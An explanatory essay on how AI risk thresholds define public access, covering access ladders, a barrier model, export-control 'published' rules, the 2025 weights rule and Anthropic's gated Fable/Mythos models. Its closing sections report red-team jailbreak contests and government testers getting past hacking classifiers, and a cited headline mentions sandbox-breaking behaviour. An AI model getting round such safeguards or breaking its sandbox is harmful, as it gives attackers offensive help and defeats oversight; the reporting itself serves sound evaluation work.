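# What counts as public access when defining AI risk thresholds

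## What it means for a dangerous AI capability to be public

An AI risk threshold is a limit set in advance that triggers a response when an AI system crosses it, such as tighter security at a company or government intervention. Many thresholds depend on who can use the system. For example, a capability may count only if it is "public", "widely available" or "within reach of a novice". A threshold's access definition is its wording on who must be able to use a capability and how easily. There is no standard definition, and the same model can be public under one and restricted under another.

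The public can have access to an AI model without having access to everything it can do. For example, a chatbot might be open to anyone with an email address and have the skill to break into computer systems, but refuse to help with hacking. The public can use this model, but mostly not for hacking, though a few people may find a way round the refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the company offers one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, meaning training, filters and monitoring intended to stop it from giving harmful help. Organisations must apply to use Mythos.

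### Why a threshold needs an access definition

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of threshold that are often lumped together in everyday usage. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have thresholds of this kind. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold specifies something an AI system can do, and a compute threshold specifies how much computation was used to train it (the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations). The paper recommends that companies reason from risk but, for now, rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

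The risk from a chatbot's hacking skill depends on who can use it, leaving aside systems that act on their own. The same skill poses a very different risk in a free app than it does when only fifty vetted engineers have access. Koessler and colleagues give a sample threshold under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Estimating that increase requires some idea of how many cybercriminals can get access to the system.

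Existing thresholds often don't specify who would have to be able to use a dangerous capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), company frameworks and compute rules specify what developers must do as capability rises, but little about who may obtain that capability downstream. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but those figures alone don't specify how many people would have to be able to cause it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for often failing to make clear whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. Companies could be more specific, since the commitments that 16 of them made in Seoul in 2024 allow for thresholds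 based on safeguards and deployment contexts as well as capabilities.

Definitions of access appear in company risk frameworks, export controls and forecasting questions. Company risk frameworks consist largely of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which a company takes stated precautions if a model reaches a stated capability. The definition of that capability may include the kind of person the model could help. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad or to share them with foreign nationals, and they generally exempt what is already published. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that they applied to Mythos 5 for a time in 2026. Forecasting questions ask people to estimate the probability that an event, such as the public release of a model with some ability, will happen by a set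 date, and someone must later decide whether it did.

### Availability and access

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. If a model has open weights, anyone can download them and run the model, and the developer can never recall the copies. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers. People use it through an app or an API (an interface for programs), so the provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts.

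*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's availability, meaning whether the developer has released it and to whom, from access, meaning whether people have what they need to use it. The paper divides access along three axes: resourcing, technical usability and utility.

Resourcing, mostly hardware and money, can make an open-weight model harder to access than a closed one. In early 2025, by one estimate, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight high-end graphics processors. That meant about $200,000 before paying for servers, or $300,000 to run the model at its original precision. OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $30 per million of output. For someone with $50 to spend, GPT-4 was far easier to access than a private copy of Llama. But other firms also hosted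 Llama, at $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a single graphics processor or even a personal computer. The price of access therefore depends a good deal on what third parties do after a model's release.

Technical usability depends on the software and documentation around a model, such as a chat window, a working API, or decent instructions. Setting up bare weights takes some engineering, but a good interface makes that unnecessary for honest and malicious users alike. Solaiman and colleagues point to deepfake apps, which put a purpose-built interface on top of an image generator. People, including minors, have used these apps to make sexual images of others without consent.

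Utility is whether a model's abilities are useful to the person who has it. Language coverage is the clearest example. The documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight languages, while DeepSeek v3 covered dozens, including Vietnamese, so a fraudster who writes only in Vietnamese gets more from DeepSeek.

The axes overlap, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. Adapting a model, for example, takes both money and skill. The axes are also a checklist rather than a measurement, since nearly every item has both a benefit and a risk and there is no way to add them up. Limits on a user's age or country are listed under technical usability, although country limits fit poorly there.

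In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether a model's weights become "widely available" when 10,000 entities have them, when a million do, or when they are openly published. Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models, didn't choose a threshold in its reply. It said that weights can be available but still out of reach for people who lack the computers or skill to use them. It also distinguished breadth of access from scale, since a gated programme can admit a small but varied group of people.

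### A ladder of access levels

An older approach puts every release on one scale. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sets out seven levels of access and rates the risk of malicious use at each.

| Level | What outsiders get | Risk of malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Low |
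| 2. Query API | Answers from a hosted model, usually filtered | Low-medium |
| 3. Modular API | Answers and some view of the model's workings, still hosted | Medium |
| 4. Gated download | Files to keep, after registering or applying | Medium-high |
| 5. Ungated download | Files for anyone, with some components held back | Medium-high |
| 6. Fully open | Every component, for anyone | High |

The ratings date from December 2023 and rest partly on a working group's judgement. Some hard evidence supported the ratings at the top of the scale, as researchers had just removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models, Llama 2-Chat 13B, for less than $200.

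The ladder fits the opening case badly. Fable and Mythos are both hosted models that answer queries, so both belong around Level 2, yet one blocks dangerous requests and the other exists partly to serve them. Brammer includes a level for gated downloads but none for hosted models whose providers lift the filters for vetted customers. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, object to single scales more generally, because a spectrum can suggest that what people can do with a model increases linearly with openness in every field. They prefer to ask which part of the model is available, what people may do with it (query it, inspect it, retrain it) and which group those people belong to. These questions distinguish Fable from Mythos well enough, but the answers don't indicate how many people could do harm.

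### Counting the people who could misuse a capability

A simple model gets closer to that number. Start with a population and ask what share of it gets past each of five barriers:

people able to misuse the capability = population × skill × money × time × identity × safeguards

Here "skill" is the share of people skilled enough to use the model's help, "identity" is the share the provider will accept as customers, and so on. Suppose a country has 100 million adults and the capability is breaking into company networks with the help of a hosted model. The figures below are made up.

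| Barrier | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2% | 2,000,000 |
| Money | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| Time | 10% | 100,000 |
| Identity | 50% | 50,000 |
| Safeguards | 1% | 500 |

The figure of 500 can change while the model's capabilities stay the same. If the provider switches off the safeguards, it rises to 50,000. If the provider publishes the weights, the identity barrier also disappears and the figure rises to 100,000, or perhaps half that if running the model privately costs more. An interface that raises the skill share from 2% to 10% would increase the original 500 to 2,500.

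Multiplying the fractions is valid only if the barriers are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't affect the odds of passing another, and they plainly aren't. People who know how to break into networks are probably better than average at getting round a chatbot's refusals. In the table, 1% of adults, or a million people, can get round them. If all of them are among the two million with the skill, then half of the skilled people get past the safeguards, rather than the one in a hundred used in the table, and the final figure rises from 500 to 25,000. Multiplying can also give too high a figure. If everyone who has the time lacks the money, nobody gets through.

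The correct calculation multiplies conditional shares, starting with the share of people who have the skill, then the share of *those people* who have the money, then the share of those who also have the time, and so on. Without the conditional shares, the five percentages only show that the true number is between zero and one million, the size of the smallest group, which is the people who can beat the safeguards.

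Barriers also depend on one another. Someone with money can hire skilled people, and someone with time can learn the skills. Safeguards often work by raising the other barriers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every all-purpose method of bypassing its filters, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale. Such a safeguard is partly a time barrier and partly a money barrier, so counting safeguards, time and money separately counts the same obstacle more than once.

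A worse problem for the model is that people share what they have. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers, case by case. Brammer recounts that the weights were circulating online about a week after the company began taking requests. The share of the public that Meta would have approved no longer mattered, because one leak had let everybody else past the identity barrier. Similarly, one person can strip the safety training from an open model and upload the result, or wrap it in an app, for others to use. If each of the 500 people in the table had just a 1% chance of passing on what they had, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%. Hosted models leak too, through stolen API keys for example, but a provider can cancel a stolen key, while it has no way to revoke weights that someone has downloaded.

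Most people who could misuse a capability don't want to, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a biological or chemical attack also needs materials and equipment that no model supplies. Some of the people who could misuse it were also able to before the release. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existed before. The relevant figure is the number of people who become able because of the release, together with any extra damage that those who were already able can now do. This figure depends on which older tools one assumes people had.

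### Three tests for an access definition

The barrier model is too crude to produce a reliable count of able people, but it suggests three criteria for an access definition. The verdict should change when the set of able people changes (responsiveness) and only then (stability), and an outsider should be able to check it (checkability). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a usable standard for checkability, which is that a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion about a model.

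Under one definition, a capability is public once anyone can open an account with a model that has it. An outsider can check that in five minutes, but the definition is neither responsive nor stable. When the provider in the example switches off its safeguards, the number of people able to use the capability rises a hundredfold, yet the capability is exactly as "public" as before. The classification can also change when access barely does. If a company closes sign-ups for a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers and on other firms' servers, the capability no longer counts as public, even though hardly anyone has lost the ability to use it.

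At the opposite extreme, a capability is public once 10,000 people could misuse it. This definition is responsive, at least to changes that cross the line, and it is stable by construction. But it is nearly impossible to check, because five known percentages were consistent with any number of people from zero to a million. Koessler and colleagues describe much the same trade-off among thresholds themselves: training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, while risk estimates address the right quantity but are mostly inaccurate.

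A definition can fail one of these tests for a legitimate reason. Someone writing a forecasting question needs an answer that strangers will accept on a fixed date, and may be willing to give up some responsiveness for it. A company deciding whether to release a model has less excuse, since it can check its own logs and test its own filters.

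## Published weights and the export-control meaning of public

The US Export Administration Regulations exempt published material. Under this exemption, an AI model counts as public if and only if its weights are open, regardless of what it costs to run or how many people use it.

### What "published" means

The definition in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of the regulations, has four elements. The material must be unclassified. It must be "technology" (roughly, know-how) or "software", so publishing a machine's blueprint doesn't exempt the machine itself from export controls. Someone must have made the material available to the public. It must also come without "restrictions upon its further dissemination", so that whoever gets it can pass it on.

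The regulation gives five examples of how to publish something. The first four are subscriptions open to anyone, libraries and other public collections, unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show, and unlimited distribution in any other form, such as posting on a public website. Open weights normally qualify through the website example. The fifth is submission for publication. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm counts as published once its author sends it to journal editors, conference organisers or certain researchers, even if only three reviewers have seen it, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted.

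The definition doesn't require a minimum number of readers or a low price. An earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, required books, periodicals and electronic media to be free or cost no more than their reproduction and distribution. A database with a $5,000 subscription would presumably have failed that test, but it meets the current definition if anybody may subscribe and pass on the contents.

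Published material isn't "subject to" the regulations, so it needs no licence for any destination. This makes practical sense because a licence controls who receives something, and there is little left to control once everyone can download it. There are two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets separate conditions. Files for making guns also stay under the regulations if someone posts them online in a format ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool.

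Some model releases are hard to classify. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* counts material on a public website with "no access controls" as publicly available. A download page that asks for a name and an institution might not meet that description. Under the regulation itself, a form that accepts everyone probably resembles an open subscription, but the case-by-case approval Meta used for its first LLaMA model probably doesn't. The leak of LLaMA's weights is even harder to classify, because the definition doesn't specify who has to publish the material.

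### The older test for mass-market software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of sensitive goods and technologies, which each country then enforces under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* include changes agreed as recently as December 2025, but their exemption for mass-market software is much older. An early text of the *General Software Note* exempts software that meets two conditions:

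- **A transaction test.** Shops sell the software from stock "without restriction", over the counter, by mail order or by telephone. Later versions add electronic sales.
- **A skill test.** The software is "designed for installation by the user without further substantial support by the supplier".

The note separately exempts software "in the public domain", which it defines in almost the same words as the US definition of "published". It adds that copyright restrictions don't take software out of the public domain. This helps classify open-weight models, many of which come with licences. A licence that only reserves copyright wouldn't change a model's status, but one that forbids users to pass the files on looks like a restriction on dissemination.

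The US version of the note, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls), gives mass-market software a weaker exemption than published software gets. Mass-market software remains subject to the regulations, but exporters can send it to all but a few countries without a licence.

The mass-market test comes closer than "published" to measuring what ordinary people can do. A small model inside a $20 phone app passes both parts of the test, because anyone can buy the app and it installs automatically. Anthropic's Mythos would fail the transaction part, because organisations have to apply for access. The bare weights of a very large model would probably fail the skill part, because setting them up takes engineers, but the weights could still be exempt as public-domain material.

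Customers of a hosted chatbot never receive a copy of the model, so there is no software for the note to exempt, even though the chatbot seems to be an ideal mass-market product because anyone can subscribe and there is nothing to install. The skill test covers only help from the supplier. If a hobbyist writes a free installer for a difficult program, many more people can use it, but the supplier's design hasn't changed.

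### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made export controls on AI model weights depend on whether the weights had been published. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights nobody has published. It classed weights as technology rather than software, so developers could not use the mass-market exemption for software.

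The classification covered the weights of any model trained with "10<sup>26</sup> or more 'operations'", subject to the exclusions below. Operations are the individual calculations in training, including later fine-tuning but not data collection. In the rule's simple example, a basic network performs about two operations per parameter (weight) to produce an output for each piece of training data, and four more to adjust the parameters. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10<sup>26</sup> after about 17 trillion tokens of text.

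The count could also include operations used to train and run other models. Suppose a developer trained a model with 6×10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text written by a second model. The second model took 8×10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and another 10<sup>24</sup> to write the text. Because more than a tenth of the training used such text, the developer had to add the operations spent writing it. If the second model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it, for a total of 1.41×10<sup>26</sup>, which is over the threshold. If the weights were published, the total was 6.1×10<sup>25</sup>.

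Sending weights covered by 4E091 to any other country required a licence, although an exception let many companies based in the US or 18 allied places send them without one if they met security conditions. For most other destinations, the default was to deny applications. The rule also covered foreign-made weights if developers had trained them on certain chips made with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold because weaker models were already stored all over the world and government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

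Three exclusions depended on what was already published:

- **Published weights.** The rule didn't cover them, however much computation had gone into them.
- **Further training of a published model.** Someone who trained an open model further and kept the result private needed no licence for it if the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2.5×10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction has 2×10<sup>25</sup>, but the regulation itself has 2.5×10<sup>25</sup>.)
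- **Closed models behind the best open one.** A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than the benchmark figure.

The benchmark figure was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. That published model's developer may have trained it less efficiently and used more operations.

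### A worked example

Suppose the best open model needed less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train until a company published a new one trained with 4×10<sup>26</sup>. If the new model is both the largest and the most capable open model, and no published method could match it with less computation, the benchmark figure becomes 4×10<sup>26</sup>.

| Model | Total training operations | Licence before the release? | Licence after it? |
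|---|---|---|---|
| The new open model | 4×10<sup>26</sup> | Not yet public | No |
| Closed model A | 0.9×10<sup>26</sup> | No | No |
| Closed model B | 3×10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | No |
| Closed model C | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| Private version of the open model, with 0.8×10<sup>26</sup> of further training | 4.8×10<sup>26</sup> | Did not exist | No |
| Private version of the open model, with 1.5×10<sup>26</sup> of further training | 5.5×10<sup>26</sup> | Did not exist | Yes |

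Every closed model from 10<sup>26</sup> up to just under 4×10<sup>26</sup> is no longer controlled, including model B, which has not changed. The allowance for further training also rises. Before the release, 25% of the benchmark figure was less than 2.5×10<sup>25</sup>, so the fixed minimum applied. Now the allowance is 25% of 4×10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup>. A company can add that much training to the open model, an amount that once made a closed model subject to control, and export the result freely without publishing it.

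The private version with 1.5×10<sup>26</sup> operations of further training exceeds the allowance, so its owner would need a licence to send it to one customer abroad (leaving aside the exception for allies). But if the owner posted the weights on a public website, they would count as published and nobody would need a licence. If the new version were also the best open model, the benchmark figure could rise again and exempt more closed models from the licence requirement.

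The rule specified that algorithmic improvements shouldn't lower the benchmark figure, so that exporters could rely on an exemption they already had. Without this provision, if published methods could match the open model with half the computation, the figure would be 2×10<sup>26</sup>, model B would still need a licence, and the allowance would be only 5×10<sup>25</sup>.

For closed models, the rule's introduction describes the exclusion as covering those "less powerful" than the best open model. But the regulation compares amounts of computation, and a model trained with less computation can be more capable. If the developer of model B had secret training methods twice as efficient as the published ones, its 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve as much as 6×10<sup>26</sup> operations with published methods. Model B would then probably be more capable than the open model and still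 be exempt. This is a realistic worry, since the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computing resources.

The rule also used an aggregate of widely used benchmarks to judge the best open model. A closed model could be worse than it on average but much better at virology, and that difference would not count. Specialised models could escape the rule even more easily. The bureau warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data might help non-experts make weapons, but training such models has generally taken far less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

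### The rule's legal status

The government never enforced the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, although the department was acting as if the rule had already been rescinded.

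The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091, so the US no longer has a special export classification for model weights based on training compute. The definition of "published" is older than the 2025 rule and doesn't depend on it. The government can still act against particular closed models, as it did in its June 2026 order against two from Anthropic.

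### NTIA's "widely available" weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, had asked when model weights count as "widely available." Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, set no minimum number of people with access. It used the phrase for weights that a developer has released openly so that the public can download them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which commissioned the report, likewise gave posting on the internet as its example of wide availability.

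In practice, "widely available" is close to "published", but defining it by the number of people with access would have separated the two. If 10,000 approved researchers had a model's weights and had promised not to share them, the weights would be widely available under the lower of the two figures in NTIA's question but still unpublished under export law. With that many holders, a leak would also be quite likely.

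NTIA recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them for the time being. Officials would collect evidence about what models can do, evaluate whether the risks had grown enough to justify action, and act if they had, possibly by restricting some releases. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited NTIA's report when it exempted open weights, and it repeated the commitment to monitor them.

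### Testing the definition

Of the three tests for an access definition, publication does best on checkability, because anyone can look for a download page and read the terms. The definition also reflects that publication is irreversible, since other people's copies still work after the developer deletes the files. It covers material that someone "has" made available, so a developer who deletes the files a week later has arguably still published them.

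The rest of the 2025 rule was much harder to check. Outsiders usually don't know how much computation a closed model took, and the benchmark figure depended on an estimate of what it would take to reproduce somebody else's model. Exporters could rely on official guidance or technical opinions, if any existed, or ask the bureau to classify their model.

The definition responds much less to changes in who can use a model. An open model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would fill 2,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $25,000 per processor, roughly the price implied by the earlier estimate for Llama, the processors alone would cost $625,000, excluding servers. Very few people could run such a model privately, but it is public under export law from the day its developer posts the files. If a cloud company then starts hosting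 it for a few dollars per million tokens, many thousands of people gain access, but the model's legal status doesn't change.

By contrast, export law treats a closed model's weights as unpublished even if anyone can use the model through a free app, it has 100 million users, and the provider turns off its safeguards.

The 2025 rule deliberately placed no new restrictions on hosted access. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control where weights were stored while letting people abroad keep using the models through apps and APIs. Treating weights and hosted access differently makes sense because a provider can cut off a customer but can't take back a copy of the weights. The rule therefore tracked the risk of losing control of a model fairly well, but it wasn't designed to count the people who could misuse one.

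Export law can also cover remote use. The rule that repealed 4E091 also requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this a logical extension of its limits on selling the chips to those companies directly. A similar rule for models would depend on who can use them remotely as well as who holds a copy.

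### Does exempting open weights defeat the control?

The bureau's own reasoning can be used against the exemption. It set a strict licensing policy for closed weights because it considered the risk from "even one case of diversion" extreme. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might permanently have the model's full abilities, and copies would be hard to stop. Yet a developer could avoid licensing by publishing the weights, which would make them available to everyone, including terrorist groups. As the worked example shows, one such release would also have lifted the control on weaker closed models. The developer would not have had to be American, because the benchmark figure depended on the best published model from any country.

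Published weights can't be recalled, which is a good argument against controlling them after release. It also supports the exclusion for weaker closed models, since, as the Bureau of Industry and Security argued, nobody has a reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free. But it isn't a reason to let developers publish freely in the first place. If anything, because a release is permanent, there is more reason to check a model beforehand.

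The two exceptions to the definition of "published" also show that the exemption was a choice. Gun files posted online are just as hard to recall as weights, yet they remain controlled if they are ready to load into a machine. The regulations control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any "informational value". One could say the same of model weights, which are useful for what they do when run and which hardly anyone reads for information. Controlling published weights wouldn't retrieve the files, but it could deter people from posting them.

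The stronger reply is that open weights have benefits. The bureau pointed to small research groups that study model safety and defences against cyberattacks, and to small companies that build products the big developers don't, including many of the best translation apps. Open weights also let governments and independent researchers examine a model's risks for themselves. A licensing requirement would apply to these users as well as to malicious ones.

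In January 2025 the exemption was easier to justify because it seemed to carry little risk. No open model was known to have been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. The bureau concluded only that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks, based on what open models could do at the time. But the exemption had no such limit, and would have applied equally to an open model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the government changed the rule first.

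Monitoring was supposed to deal with this problem, but officials have to discover a dangerous ability before the developer publishes the weights. After that, they can restrict the next model but not the published one. To prevent the first harmful release, they would need to test models before publication, or predict from closed models what open ones will soon be able to do.

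## Hosted models with blocked capabilities

A company can release a model as a hosted service, keep the weights private, and limit what the model will do or for whom. This is called API gating. For example, if a subscriber asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the request will probably go to a weaker model.

### How gating works

Developers first block capabilities during training, by teaching the model to decline dangerous requests. This refusal behavior is part of the weights, so anyone who stole the weights would get it too, though it can be inexpensive to remove. The other safeguards run on the provider's computers, so a stolen copy would not include them.

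Classifiers are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in users' requests and in the model's output. Fable 5's classifiers for hacking work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. First, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a second language model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it.

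When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, it goes to a model from the company's less capable Opus line, and the user sees a notice. Programs that use the API get a refusal and a reason by default, but developers can switch on the same fallback.

Usage limits cap the number of requests an account can make in a given period, which slows down anyone who keeps trying variations on a blocked request. Providers also keep logs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A provider that finds misuse can close the account, which helps only if the person can't easily open another.

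Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and a stricter setting misses fewer but blocks more. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict setting catches 99 of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, or about 50,000 requests. A looser setting catches 95 and wrongly blocks 0.5%, or about 5,000. Total blocks fall by about 90%, but someone who saw only that total could not tell that the classifier still stops nearly all the harmful requests, or that it now misses five of them instead of one.

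### From a restricted preview to a general release

A data leak revealed the first Mythos-class model in March 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers under Project Glasswing. At the time, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

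Less than three months later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, so it may have had commercial reasons too.

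After a suspension in June under a US export order, Anthropic restored both models, then released a 5.1 pair on 1 September and a 5.2 pair on 9 November. The two models in each new pair again share one set of weights.

Over the same months, Anthropic changed what Fable blocks. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, it let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for security flaws, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally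 strong, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

For hacking, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
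| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

The phrase "widely available" makes this list partly a definition of access. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, Fable's help with finding that kind of flaw moves from the second category to the third, even though Fable hasn't changed.

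### Scores with and without safeguards

Kembery and colleagues recommended in 2024 that evaluators test models under different styles of access and report any discrepancies. Anthropic has partly done this. It published hacking scores for Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, but none for Fable 5, because these tests consistently triggered the classifiers and Opus 4.8 responded instead. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 4.8's scores as a close guide to what Fable users get.

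| Test | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a working exploit, for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of open-source targets where the model found a flaw and gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: share of known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147: share of attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

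On CyberGym, the safeguards withhold less than six percentage points, so most of the skill is available to the public. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeds ten times as often as Opus 4.8, though that test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences, so the scores don't translate directly into attacks on real users. The two tests support quite different answers to whether Mythos-level hacking was public in June 2026.

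Opus 4.8's scores may also overstate what the public gets. Anthropic switched off all safeguards for ExploitBench, but Opus 4.8 normally has its own safeguards against hacking. When Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable with the fallback disabled, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress.

Less has been published comparing the 5.2 pair. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both models on only one test, of scientific research by AI agents, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For hacking and protein design, it gives scores only for Mythos. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%. In most apps, Fable 5.2 sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, both older than Opus 5.5, so the gap between Mythos and Fable on flagged hacking requests is probably wider than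 those 8.7 points.

In early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The 95% figure measures how rarely ordinary customers run into the safeguards, not how many dangerous requests get through.

### How well safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Some work for a single task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all tasks in a dangerous field.

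Safeguards improved in 2025 but could still be broken. Anthropic had 183 people attack a prototype of its classifiers for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When the company put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed to find them rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

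Anthropic published mixed results from the June 2026 tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards in the model's system card. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts, over roughly 1,000 hours, to get past very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable itself had 2,000 submissions, none successful. The UK AI Security Institute got further in much less time. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

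Zero successes in 2,000 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. If each try had an independent 0.15% chance of succeeding, all 2,000 would fail about 5% of the time (0.9985<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.05), and another 2,000 tries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers might succeed more often, because they learn from their failures and wouldn't face the contestants' restrictions.

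Fable's safeguards were still a clear improvement on earlier ones. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. One outside firm exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 behind Fable-like safeguards, but it needed five days just to adapt its approach to the launch version. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, after which it would have to find and fix whatever the experts had discovered.

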